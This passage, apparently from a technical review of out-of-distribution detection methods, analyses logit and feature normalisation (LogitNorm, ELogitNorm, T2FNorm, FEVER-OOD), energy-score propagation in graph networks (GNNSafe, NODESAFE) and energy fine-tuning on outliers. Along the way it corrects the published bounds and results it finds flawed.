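With ELogitNorm, every score got worse on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, mainly because the networks were worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 images. SCALE's AUROC against CIFAR-10, for example, fell from 79.26% to 74.99%. The supplement's statement that ELogitNorm consistently improves both near- and far-OOD detection is therefore wrong.

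Ding and colleagues also report that LogitNorm works poorly with ReAct, which they attribute to collapsed features. The poor result may depend on the setting. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), where networks learn tasks one after another, LogitNorm training improved ReAct, though ReAct still performed worse than softmax confidence and the maximum logit.

ELogitNorm loses little accuracy compared with cross-entropy. After 100 epochs, its accuracy was 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and 76.67% on CIFAR-100, both about 0.6 points lower than cross-entropy's. After 200 epochs, the differences were 0.1 points or less. On ImageNet-200, it was slightly more accurate than cross-entropy after both training lengths.

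ELogitNorm's calibration depends on how the developer scales the logits. On CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error was 26.7% with raw logits and 1.8%, the lowest in the comparison, with logits divided by D(h). With raw logits, cross-entropy training gave a far lower error of 3.3%, so the paper's claim that ELogitNorm has the lowest error regardless of scaling does not hold. The comparison also omitted fitting a single temperature after training, which was enough to calibrate LogitNorm in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

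In a further test on ImageNet-200, altered images of known classes, such as drawings and blurred photographs, counted as in-distribution. Compared with cross-entropy, ELogitNorm raised far-OOD AUROC from 66.11% to 73.62% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 54.35% to 52.29%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

### Normalising the features instead

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, encourage short features on unfamiliar inputs. Their method normalises the feature vector h, not the logits. During training, the last layer receives h/(τ‖h‖), which always has a length of 10 when τ = 0.1. At test time, the network uses the same normalised vector to choose a class, but for OOD detection it computes a second set of logits from h/τ, whose length can vary.

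This loss does act on the null space. A null-space component increases ‖h‖ without affecting the logits, so it makes the components that do affect them smaller after normalisation. For correctly classified training examples, the loss falls when the null-space component shrinks.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature length was 0.90 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones, a ratio of about 6, compared with 2.8 for LogitNorm and 1.1 for cross-entropy. Regmi and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images activate fewer features because they lack the patterns those features respond to. As with LogitNorm, the loss does not depend on the length of h, so it does not guarantee this difference.

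The method depends on the difference in length. When Regmi and colleagues also normalised the features for OOD scoring, the FPR95 of softmax confidence rose from 19.7% to 48.66%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found a similar effect for a score based on the curvature of the loss. Full feature normalisation made familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly indistinguishable, while partial normalisation helped.

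The next table gives the average FPR95 over three architectures and nine OOD sets. DICE computes the energy after removing the less important weights of the last layer.

| Training data | Score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative energy | 34.5 | 55.3 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DICE | 40.6 | 32.7 | 23.2 |
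| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 79.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Negative energy | 75.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | DICE | 72.2 | 65.3 | 60.6 |

With softmax confidence, T2FNorm is only about two points better than LogitNorm. The difference is large with energy on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by lowering the energy score's temperature, but Regmi and colleagues treated energy as a score with no settings to tune. T2FNorm probably does not need a lower temperature because its logit vectors are longer. Its positive last-layer weights averaged 0.283, compared with 0.032 for LogitNorm.

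These averages mix near and far sets and include the flawed resized LSUN images, so they don't show whether T2FNorm avoids LogitNorm's near-OOD losses.

### Shrinking the null space

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines the energy score. Suppose a familiar input has features h and an unfamiliar one has features h + δ. If δ lies in the null space of W, then W(h + δ) = Wh and both inputs have the same energy, however long δ is. If δ is perpendicular to the null space, the logits change by at least σ_min‖δ‖, where σ_min here is the smallest non-zero singular value of W. When σ_min is small, a large difference in features can therefore have little effect on the logits.

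They propose three changes to training. The first inserts a linear layer that reduces the features to r dimensions before the last layer. The second adds the penalty λ/σ_min(W) to the loss, to raise the smallest singular value of W. The third instead adds λ times the condition number, σ_max(W)/σ_min(W), to make the singular values more equal.

Two linear layers in a row, with no activation function between them, are still a single linear map from the original features to the logits, so the inserted layer does not recover what the old last layer discarded. With 128 features and ten classes, at least 118 directions still have no effect on the logits, and the new layer now discards some of them. The inserted layer can still change how the rest of the network trains.

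The penalty on σ_min is also an indirect remedy, because a large change in the logits can leave the energy unchanged. For example, the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0, 0) are far apart but have the same energy. If the weakest direction shifts all logits equally, as in Zöngür and colleagues' ResNet-50, raising σ_min makes the mean logit more sensitive to the features, which would be the opposite of making logit sums uniform.

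Isaac-Medina and colleagues applied these changes to existing detectors that train on artificial outliers. VOS samples outliers from sparse regions of the feature space, and Dream-OOD generates outlier images with Stable Diffusion. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five runs.

| Change to training | VOS, CIFAR-10 | VOS, CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.66 | 71.01 | 50.96 |
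| Smallest-singular-value penalty only | 33.19 | 70.18 | 44.33 |
| Condition-number penalty only | 32.52 | 71.65 | 48.50 |
| Best result with r above the number of classes | 28.22 | 68.57 | 44.85 |
| r equal to the number of classes | 37.61 | 68.65 | 42.77 |

The best VOS results came from combining a moderately smaller feature space (r = 96 and r = 114) with the singular-value penalty. The penalties alone changed the VOS results by little more than a point, which for CIFAR-10 is less than the standard deviation between runs. The best CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and choosing the best of several settings tends to exaggerate gains.

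Setting r to the number of classes leaves the last layer with no null space unless some of its weights are redundant, so it should have worked best if the null space were the main source of error. But on CIFAR-10 it raised VOS's FPR95 to 37.61% and cut accuracy from 94.83% to 91.95%. For Dream-OOD, however, it gave the best results on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, FPR95 fell from 39.33% to 36.50% with the singular-value penalty added. Without the extra layer, the penalty raised FPR95 to 65.25%, possibly because it disturbed an already trained last layer.

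According to the supplement of the earlier version, *FEVER-OOD* (2024), training with r = 10 on CIFAR-10 failed when either penalty had even a fairly small weight. There was no way to determine a suitable weight in advance.

### Information that only the features contain

Clipping, normalising or otherwise bounding a trained network's logits cannot recover feature differences that the last layer has already discarded. Retraining with a bounded loss can change the features and the last layer, and therefore which differences are discarded, but a last layer with more input features than classes still discards some. Using those differences requires a score computed directly from the features.

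Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) do this in *ViM*. They find the main directions in which the training features vary, measure the length of the part of h outside those directions, and subtract a multiple of that length from the negative energy. On BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM's average AUROC over four OOD sets was 90.91%, against 86.62% for the best existing method. On a standard ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues list a higher AUROC for ViM than for energy on far-OOD data (92.68% against 89.47%) but a lower one on near-OOD data (72.08% against 75.89%).

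Zöngür and colleagues' experiments show the same difference between near and far sets. They split the features of the ResNet-50 into a strong part, which has a large effect on the logits, and a weak part, which has little or none, and scored each by its cosine similarity to the training features. On the far sets, the weak part had an AUROC of 92.74%, against 76.34% for the strong part. On the near sets, the strong part did better, with 70.18% against 67.51%. Combining the weak part with a version of SCALE that uses only the strong part raised near-OOD AUROC from SCALE's 81.36% to 84.24%. However, the weak part is not reliable by itself on every network. On MobileNetV2, it averaged 76.20% over four sets, compared with 84.91% for plain energy.

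## Penalising unequal logit lengths and sums in graph networks

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm come from image classification, where a detector scores each input separately. In a graph, the inputs are linked, for example by citations between papers or friendships between users. A detector can correct an input's score using the scores of its neighbours. This often helps, but it also means one extreme logit vector can affect the decisions on several inputs. Yang and colleagues designed NODESAFE's two training penalties to prevent this.

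### Node classification and score propagation

In node classification, every node of a graph has a feature vector, but only some nodes have a known class. The citation network Cora, for example, contains 2,708 papers on seven topics, connected by 5,429 citations. The classifier learns from the labelled papers and predicts the topics of the others.

A common classifier for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN). In each layer, it mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours:

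h_i (new) = σ( Σ_j W·h_j / √(d_i·d_j) )

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, d_i is the number of terms in node i's sum, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The last layer outputs the logits. With two layers, a node's logits depend on all nodes up to two links away.

These logits give each node a negative energy in the usual way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced GNNSafe, which adds score propagation as a second step. If s_i is the score of node i and n_i the number of its neighbours, each round of propagation computes

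s_i (new) = α·s_i + (1 − α)·(1/n_i)·Σ_j s_j

where the sum runs over the neighbours only. By default, GNNSafe runs two rounds with α = 0.5, so a node's own score and its neighbours' average count equally. The step has no trained parameters, and it works the same way for energies and negative energies.

Wu and colleagues reason that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so neighbours provide evidence about each other. They prove that each round of propagation moves a node's score towards its neighbours' average, but this does not establish their conclusion that propagation can widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. Averaging can never produce a score above the previous highest or below the previous lowest. Propagation more likely helps by reducing noise. Suppose a node's four neighbours all belong to its own group, ID or OOD, and that scores vary independently around the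 group's average with a standard deviation of 2. One round reduces the standard deviation to 1.1 and leaves the average unchanged, so the two groups overlap less.

Links between ID and OOD nodes have the opposite effect. If half of every node's neighbours belong to the other group, one round of propagation halves the gap between the group averages. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* that propagation may fail when such links dominate. Similarity between the classes of neighbouring nodes does not reliably indicate this risk. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* that two neighbours from different known classes are both ID, while an OOD node can have mostly ID neighbours.

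Wu and colleagues tested GNNSafe on three kinds of synthetic OOD data. Structure manipulation generates a new graph with random links, feature interpolation gives nodes new features by blending existing ones, and label leave-out treats some of the classes as OOD. They also used two natural shifts. On Twitch, a streaming site, the ID nodes are users in the German social network and the OOD nodes are users in the Spanish, French and Russian networks. On Arxiv, a network of scientific papers, the ID nodes are papers from before 2015 and the OOD nodes are those from after 2017.

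Propagation raised the energy score's AUROC in all these tests. On Cora, it rose from 71.7% to 87.5% for structure manipulation, from 86.2% to 93.4% for feature interpolation and from 91.4% to 92.8% for label leave-out. It rose from 51.2% to 66.8% on Twitch and from 64.2% to 71.1% on Arxiv. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of propagation rounds from 1 to 64, AUROC first rose and then fell. Repeating propagation endlessly on a connected graph would give every node the same score, so it has to stop while the scores still differ.

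### When an extreme neighbour does harm

Suppose a node has a negative energy of 2 and two neighbours with scores of 3 and 40. The neighbours average 21.5, so one round with equal weighting gives the node a score of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 21.5 = 11.75

A detector with a threshold of 6 would reject the node before propagation but accept it afterwards. If the node is OOD, the extreme neighbour has caused an error. The effect of one extreme neighbour shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, because each one has a weight of (1 − α)/n_i. If the node had 99 neighbours with scores of 3 and one with a score of 40, its new score would be only 2.7.

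Yang and colleagues treat different extremes as harmful. They call very high energies outliers among OOD nodes, and very low energies outliers among ID nodes. They base their argument on an OOD node with one neighbour whose energy is so high that it lifts the neighbours' average above the node's own energy. Propagation then raises the node's energy. The algebra is correct, but a higher energy makes a node look less familiar, so the extreme neighbour helps the detector to reject this OOD node.

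Whether an extreme score helps or harms depends on the node that receives it:

| Score of the extreme neighbour | Effect on an ID node | Effect on an OOD node |
|---|---|---|
| Very high negative energy | Helps the detector accept it | Can cause wrong acceptance |
| Very low negative energy | Can cause wrong rejection | Helps the detector reject it |

An OOD node with a very low negative energy does harm if it has ID neighbours. In a graph where most links join nodes of the same group, the more serious problem is an OOD node that the detector scores as very familiar, or an ID node that it scores as very unfamiliar. The detector misjudges that node, and propagation spreads the error to others in its group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* that energy-based detectors systematically misclassify OOD nodes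 with long feature vectors as ID.

In the conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also argue more generally for avoiding extremes, because a larger variance within the ID and OOD groups makes their scores overlap more. This is true when the scores spread towards the other group. But if the highest ID scores rise without passing to OOD neighbours, neither FPR95 nor AUROC gets worse. Reducing the variance is therefore useful mainly when it removes low ID scores or high OOD scores.

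### The bound term and the uniformity term

NODESAFE keeps GNNSafe's propagation and changes the logits it starts from. The bound term penalises differences in length between the logit vectors of the nodes. Let M_norm be the average length over all n nodes. Then

M_norm = (1/n)·Σ_v ‖z_v‖

L_bound = (1/M_norm) · average of (‖z_v‖ − M_norm)²

The penalty is the variance of the logit lengths divided by their mean. For two nodes with lengths 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and the variance is 1, so the penalty is 0.2.

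The uniformity term does the same for the logit sums. If S_v is the sum of node v's logits and M_sum is the average of these sums,

L_uniform = (1/M_sum) · average of (S_v − M_sum)²

Despite its name, this term does not require uniform class probabilities. Two nodes with logits (5, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 5) have the same sum and incur no penalty, although the classifier is confident about both.

Yang and colleagues combine the two terms and add them to the classification loss:

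L = L_class + λ₂·[λ₁·L_uniform + (1 − λ₁)·L_bound]

L_class is the ordinary cross-entropy. A second version, NODESAFE++, also trains on outlier nodes and adds a loss that pushes ID and outlier energies past fixed margins. The default weights are λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1, which give the bound term a weight of 0.999 and the uniformity term a weight of 0.001.

For NODESAFE++, the paper describes a uniformity term that treats ID and outlier nodes separately and a bound term that covers them together. Separate treatment would allow the two groups to have different logit sums. However, the printed formula subtracts the average over all nodes, which would pull both groups' sums towards the same value. This discrepancy could affect detection, since a difference in mean logit helps tell the groups apart.

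### How the two penalties change the logits

The paper's appendix derives a long gradient for each penalty. Both become much shorter once we use the fact that deviations from an average add up to zero. For one node with logits z, we get

∇L_bound = (2/n)·(‖z‖/M_norm − 1)·z/‖z‖

∇L_uniform = (2/n)·(S/M_sum − 1)·**1**

The gradient of the bound term points along the logit vector, so a gradient descent step shortens vectors that are longer than average and lengthens those that are shorter. A small step applied directly to the logits changes the confidence but not the logits' direction or the predicted class. LogitNorm also involves logit length, but its gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector, so it turns the vector with very little change in length.

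The gradient of the uniformity term is the same for every class, so a gradient step adds the same constant to all of a node's logits and leaves its class probabilities unchanged. In a real network, the nodes share weights, so either penalty can also affect classification indirectly.

How strongly each term acts depends on its gradient as well as its weight, which is 0.999 for the bound term and 0.001 for the uniformity term. Suppose a node's length and sum are both 20% above average in a network with seven classes. Before weighting, the gradient of the uniformity term is √7 (about 2.6) times as large as that of the bound term, because it moves all seven logits equally. After weighting, it is about 380 times smaller. The uniformity term can still matter when the average sum is close to zero, because ordinary differences between nodes are then large relative to that average.

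### What each penalty restrains

Each node's logits can be split into their mean m and a remainder u. The sum S equals C·m, so the uniformity term makes the mean logits more equal across nodes. The bound term acts on the length, whose square is C·m² + ‖u‖², so it restrains m and u jointly. A node with a large m and a small u can have the same length as a node with a small m and a large u.

The table shows the possible negative energies of four-class logit vectors whose mean, length or both match those of (5, 1, 0, 0). That vector has a mean logit of 1.5, a length of 5.10 and a negative energy of 5.03.

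| Fixed quantity | Lowest negative energy | Highest negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Mean logit | 2.89 | No limit |
| Length | −1.16 | 5.12 |
| Mean logit and length | 3.79 | 5.10 |

Fixing only the mean logit leaves the energy unbounded. If only the length is fixed, the energy is bounded above and below, but the range is wide because the mean logit can still be positive or negative. With both fixed, only the direction of the remainder u can vary, and the possible energies lie within 1.3 of each other. This is a theoretical reason to combine the penalties if the aim is to make energies similar.

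If ID and OOD nodes all had the same mean logit and the same logit vector length, the energy would lose most of the evidence that separates them. LogitNorm detects unfamiliar images because their logit vectors are shorter. When NODESAFE trains without outliers, it computes its penalties on familiar nodes, so OOD nodes can still have a different length or mean logit. The penalties are meant to give familiar nodes more similar scores, so that the threshold that accepts 95% of them can be higher.

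The bound term also does not set a maximum length. The penalty is zero whenever all logit vectors have the same length, whether that length is 5 or 1,000. When the lengths differ, the penalty creates some pressure to shrink them, since doubling all the logits doubles it. This pressure disappears as the lengths become equal, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit vectors of correctly classified nodes get longer. The word "bound" therefore refers to the energies possible at a given common length, not to a fixed limit on the energies of a trained network.

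### The limits on energy for a fixed length

Yang and colleagues state these limits in their Proposition 3.3. For logit vectors of length M with C classes, they put the negative energy between

log C − M/√C and log C + M/√C

The lower limit is correct, because the negative energy is at least m + log C for a given mean logit m, and the mean logit of a vector of length M is at least −M/√C. The negative energy reaches the limit when every logit equals −M/√C.

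The upper limit is wrong for long logit vectors. With C = 4 and M = 10, it is 1.39 + 5 = 6.39. The logits (10, 0, 0, 0) also have a length of 10, and their negative energy is

log(e¹⁰ + 3) = 10.0001

The error comes from an incomplete search for the maximum. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a function under a constraint, to show that exp(z_i)/z_i must be the same for every logit. It then covers only vectors whose logits are all equal. For M = 10, these are (5, 5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5, −5), with negative energies of 6.39 and −3.61.

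But the logits can satisfy the condition without being equal, because two different positive numbers, one below 1 and one above 1, can have the same ratio exp(z)/z. For M = 10, the negative energy is highest at one such vector, whose first logit is almost exactly 10 and whose other three are about 0.0005. The vector with equal positive logits isn't even a local maximum once M exceeds √C, which is 2 for four classes.

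A valid upper limit follows from two simple facts. No logit can be larger than the length of the whole vector, and negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most log C. Hence

log C − M/√C ≤ −E ≤ M + log C

For C = 4 and M = 10, the upper limit is 11.39, a little above the true maximum of 10.0001.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction, because a fixed length still bounds the energy on both sides. However, the range is wider than in the proposition, because for large M the highest possible negative energy grows in proportion to M, not M/√C. The error also affects the most ordinary cases, since a confident classifier outputs one large logit and several small ones.

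The limits hold exactly only if every logit vector has length M. The penalty only encourages the training nodes' logit vectors to have similar lengths, so a new node can still have a much longer one and an energy outside these limits.

### When the uniformity term rewards variation

The length penalty divides by the average logit length, which is never negative, but the sum penalty divides by the average logit sum, which can be negative. A negative average does not affect classification, but it can reverse the uniformity term.

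| Sums of two nodes | Average sum | Variance | Uniformity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| −3 and −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −4 and 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The first three rows have the same variance, but the penalty is 20 times as large in the second row as in the first, and it is negative in the third. The sums are further apart in the fourth row than in the third, yet the penalty is lower. Since training minimises the loss, a negative average makes the penalty encourage the variation it is supposed to reduce.

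Such averages can easily arise because cross-entropy does not favour a positive mean logit. The default weight of 0.001 limits the effect when the average sum is well away from zero, but near zero the division can more than offset this small weight.

The bound term offers some protection because it penalises nodes whose sums become so large that they lengthen the whole vector. However, the sums can still spread across the full range possible at the common length. The published formula lacks two possible safeguards. Dividing by the absolute value of M_sum would correct the sign but not the instability near zero. Dividing by M_norm instead would avoid both problems, except when all the logits are close to zero.

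### Results on five datasets

Yang and colleagues tested NODESAFE on Twitch, Arxiv and the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. For the citation networks, they used the same three kinds of synthetic OOD data as GNNSafe. They used a two-layer GCN throughout. The table shows FPR95 in per cent. The results for synthetic data are averages over the three citation networks. GNNSafe++ and NODESAFE++ are the versions that train on outliers.

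| OOD data | Plain energy | GNNSafe | NODESAFE | GNNSafe++ | NODESAFE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure manipulation | 85.1 | 64.2 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 30.2 |
| Feature interpolation | 66.0 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 26.6 |
| Label leave-out | 41.7 | 34.6 | 27.9 | 32.3 | 25.1 |
| Twitch | 91.6 | 76.2 | 47.0 | 33.6 | 3.4 |
| Arxiv | 90.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 77.4 | 75.2 |

The main result is that the penalties reduced FPR95 on structure manipulation by 28.4 percentage points without outliers and 22.7 with them. The abstract reports these differences as percentages rather than percentage points. NODESAFE without outliers also beat GNNSafe++ on all three kinds of synthetic data, which makes it a good option when a developer has no outlier examples.

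The gain for structure manipulation varied widely across datasets. FPR95 fell from 73.2% to 25.6% on Cora, from 44.6% to 23.8% on PubMed and only from 74.7% to 57.9% on Citeseer. For label leave-out on Cora, FPR95 barely changed, from 30.8% to 29.4%.

NODESAFE's results on Twitch varied so much between networks that the average is misleading. Without outliers, it cut FPR95 from 94.0% to 25.8% on the Spanish network and from 90.8% to 24.9% on the French one. On the Russian network, where GNNSafe had done much better than on the other two, FPR95 rose from 44.0% to 90.2% and AUROC fell from 87.9% to 79.4%. NODESAFE++, which used outliers from an English-language network, reduced the Russian FPR95 to 0.05%. Making the logits of familiar nodes more similar therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, even on data from the same website.

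On Arxiv, the gains were only 2.7 points without outliers and 2.2 points with them, and AUROC rose from 71.1% to 72.4% without outliers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because papers from before 2015 and after 2017 may have similar average energies, and because the classifier is weak, with an accuracy of about 53%. NODESAFE lowered this accuracy from 53.4% to 51.2%, but on Cora and Citeseer accuracy stayed the same or rose. The largest increase was from 64.9% to 69.9%, on Citeseer in the structure test.

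The gains were largest in the tests where no link joins an ID node to an OOD node. For structure manipulation, the OOD nodes belong to a separate generated graph, and on Twitch they belong to separate social networks. The gains were much smaller in label leave-out and on Arxiv, where ID and OOD nodes can be neighbours. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the main problem is extreme scores spreading between ID and OOD nodes, though the penalties may still prevent errors from spreading within each group.

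On Twitch, a single neighbour also has little influence. The smallest and largest Twitch networks average about 32 links per node, compared with four on Cora. With α = 0.5, one neighbour of an average Twitch node contributes less than 2% of its new score. Nodes with few links are more vulnerable, but a neighbour's score would have to be very unusual to change most decisions. A more direct test would compare energy scores with and without the two penalties before any propagation. All of Yang and colleagues' results for NODESAFE include propagation, so they don't separate better initial scores from less harmful mixing.

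Yang and colleagues also trained GNNSafe with LogitNorm. This combination's average FPR95 for structure manipulation was 70.8%, worse than the 64.2% of GNNSafe alone, and on Twitch it was 94.1%. They attribute these results to the lengths of the raw logit vectors, which still vary widely. But this variation helped detection in Wei and colleagues' image tests, where they lowered the temperature in the energy score. The formula used for NODESAFE does not lower it. The comparison shows that LogitNorm works poorly on these graphs with the ordinary energy score, but not that a small variation in length is always better.

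Some of the baseline figures also need caution. Yang and colleagues state that they took the results for GNNSafe and other existing methods from the GNNSafe paper. However, in that paper Wu and colleagues tested on Cora, Twitch, Arxiv, a network of Amazon products and a network of co-authors, but not on Citeseer or PubMed. For structure manipulation, the listed AUROC on both Cora and PubMed is 87.52% for GNNSafe and 90.62% for GNNSafe++. The classification accuracies also match across the two datasets, at 75.80% and 76.10%. Two datasets are very unlikely to produce four such matches, so at least some of the PubMed values are probably copying errors.

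The Cora baseline does match the original paper, and Cora's FPR95 improvement of 47.5 points is the largest of the three. NODESAFE was not tested on the Amazon and co-author networks, where GNNSafe's AUROC was already at least 97% for every kind of synthetic shift, leaving little room for improvement.

The penalties add almost no computation. On Arxiv, the largest network for which the paper lists training times, an epoch took 0.060 seconds with NODESAFE and 0.058 seconds with GNNSafe. Training with NODESAFE also reached its lowest validation loss sooner, after 61 epochs instead of 148 on Cora and after 111 instead of 145 on Arxiv. The classification loss fell faster, which suggests that the penalties affect how the network learns, so the better detection may not come only from a narrower range of energies.

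## Training energy margins and uniform predictions on outlier data

The loss that GNNSafe++ and NODESAFE++ apply to outlier nodes comes from image classification. Liu and colleagues introduced it alongside the energy score to fine-tune a classifier when examples from outside the training distribution are available. Outlier exposure, an older method, uses the same kind of examples but trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. Unlike the energy loss, it doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

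### A floor for familiar inputs and a ceiling for outliers

Write s for the negative energy of an input. The energy loss sets a floor a for ID inputs and a lower ceiling b for outliers, and penalises inputs on the wrong side:

L_energy = average over ID inputs of max(0, a − s)² + average over outliers of max(0, s − b)²

Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises quadratically. Liu and colleagues add 0.1 times this loss to the cross-entropy on ID inputs. They state the margins as energies, so their m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10 correspond to a = 23 and b = 5.

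The CIFAR-10 image in their earlier example has a negative energy of 11.19, which is 11.81 below the floor of 23, so its penalty is 11.81² = 139.5. If the house number, at 7.11, were a training outlier, it would be 2.11 above the ceiling of 5 and have a penalty of 4.5. The loss pushes the familiar image's score up until it reaches 23 and the outlier's down until it reaches 5. A familiar image with a negative energy of 300 has no penalty, and neither does an outlier at −300. Each hinge limits the energy on one side only, so the score remains unbounded.

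The hinges also change the mean logit m, because the gradient of the outlier term, 2(s − b)·p_i for logit i, sums to 2(s − b) instead of zero. For an outlier with logits (5, 1, 0, 0) and a ceiling of b = 3, the gradient is (3.94, 0.07, 0.03, 0.03), so a gradient step mainly lowers the largest logit. For (4, 4, 4, 4), every entry is 1.19, so the step lowers all four logits by the same amount. The outlier term therefore tends to make the logits equal first and then lower them together.

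An outlier's negative energy is at least m + log C, where m is its mean logit and C is the number of classes. It can therefore fall below the ceiling b only if m is at most b − log C, which is about 2.7 for ten classes and a ceiling of 5. NODESAFE's uniformity term, by contrast, is zero whenever all nodes have the same logit sum, whatever that sum is.

A network could, however, satisfy both margins with the same mean logit for every input. With ten classes, one logit of 23 and nine of about −2.56 average to zero and give a negative energy of 23, which meets the floor for familiar inputs. Ten logits of zero have the same mean but give a negative energy of 2.3, well below the ceiling of 5 for outliers.

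### Choosing the margins

Liu and colleagues tried floors from 15 to 27 and ceilings from 3 to 7, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on validation data. (Their main text swaps the two lists.) The best floor was 23 for CIFAR-10 and 27 for CIFAR-100, and the best ceiling was 5 for both. Since 27 was the highest floor they tried, a higher one might have worked better for CIFAR-100. They found that the choice of ceiling mattered little, but too high a floor could make training difficult and detection worse.

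These values may not transfer to other tasks. For a thousand classes, log C is 6.9, so a ceiling of 5 would force the mean logit of every outlier below −1.9. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing margins near the average energies of the starting network, and Shah used the median energies of validation images for the apple-leaf classifier. This rule leaves no gap between floor and ceiling if the starting network's two medians coincide.

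Researchers disagree about how much tuning the margins need. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which deals with laser scans, argues that the two margins and the temperature need careful calibration for each task, and replaces them with a relative energy margin. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) found stable results across a range of margins near the average energies of known and unknown data, on both CIFAR-100 and the 3D objects of ModelNet40. But these results are only indirect evidence about OOD detection, because the experiment measured classification accuracy after several rounds of choosing images to label.

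### Liu and colleagues' results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each WideResNet for ten epochs, which took about six minutes on one GPU. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after images that also appear in CIFAR were removed. The table shows average FPR95 over six test sets. Outlier exposure used the same outliers and training settings but used softmax confidence as its score.

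| Training data | Energy, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01 | 8.53 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 | 58.10 | 47.55 |
| SVHN | 13.83 | 4.03 | 2.45 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most of the improvement over the plain energy score comes from training on outliers, since outlier exposure achieves much of it. On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning has an average FPR95 10.55 points lower than outlier exposure, but more than half of that gain comes from the SVHN test set alone, where FPR95 is 28.97% with energy fine-tuning and 65.91% with outlier exposure. The average gain on the other five test sets is 5.3 points. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

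### Why the ideal solution is a binary classifier

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what energy fine-tuning would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let q be the probability that an input x comes from the ID data and not from the training outliers. The expected energy loss at x is then

q·max(0, a − s)² + (1 − q)·max(0, s − b)²

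If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the best score lies between the two margins, where both hinges are active. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = q·a + (1 − q)·b

With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 margins, the ideal score is 5 + 18q, so an input equally likely to come from either source should score 14. If q is exactly 1, any score of 23 or more is ideal, and if q is exactly 0, any score of 5 or less is ideal.

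The proof also has to show that this score is compatible with the best class probabilities. It starts with the logits that minimise the cross-entropy and adds the same constant to all of them to give the energy the required value. The shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in principle the network can optimise the two losses independently. This freedom to shift the logits lets a classifier store a second quantity in them, but it also makes the energy score unstable.

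The ideal score rises with q, so it ranks inputs exactly as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID data from the training outliers would. The margins affect only the ideal score's scale, so any effect they have on detection must come from imperfect training, limited data or a limited network.

The equivalence does not cover OOD inputs that differ from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested such inputs on networks trained with outliers from OpenImages, which they used because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content. The table shows FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The binary classifier shares all but its last layer with the ordinary classifier. The final column gives the average FPR95 over seven test sets from sources other than OpenImages.

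| Method | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Seven other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 63.71 | 47.87 | 60.43 | 53.01 |
| Binary classifier | 0.04 | 4.65 | 77.50 | 19.56 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1.44 | 10.39 | 65.60 | 18.59 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.46 | 9.58 | 54.05 | 15.20 |

Energy fine-tuning and the binary classifier reject nearly all OpenImages pictures, but on CIFAR-100 they do worse than the softmax confidence of a network trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the test set, FPR95 rose from 80.55% without outliers to 92.76% with energy fine-tuning, and the binary classifier's AUROC was 47.8%, below chance. Energy fine-tuning also lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5%. The training schedule may explain part of its disadvantage, since an existing network was fine-tuned for only ten epochs,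 while the other outlier methods trained for 100.

### Equal probabilities leave the mean logit free

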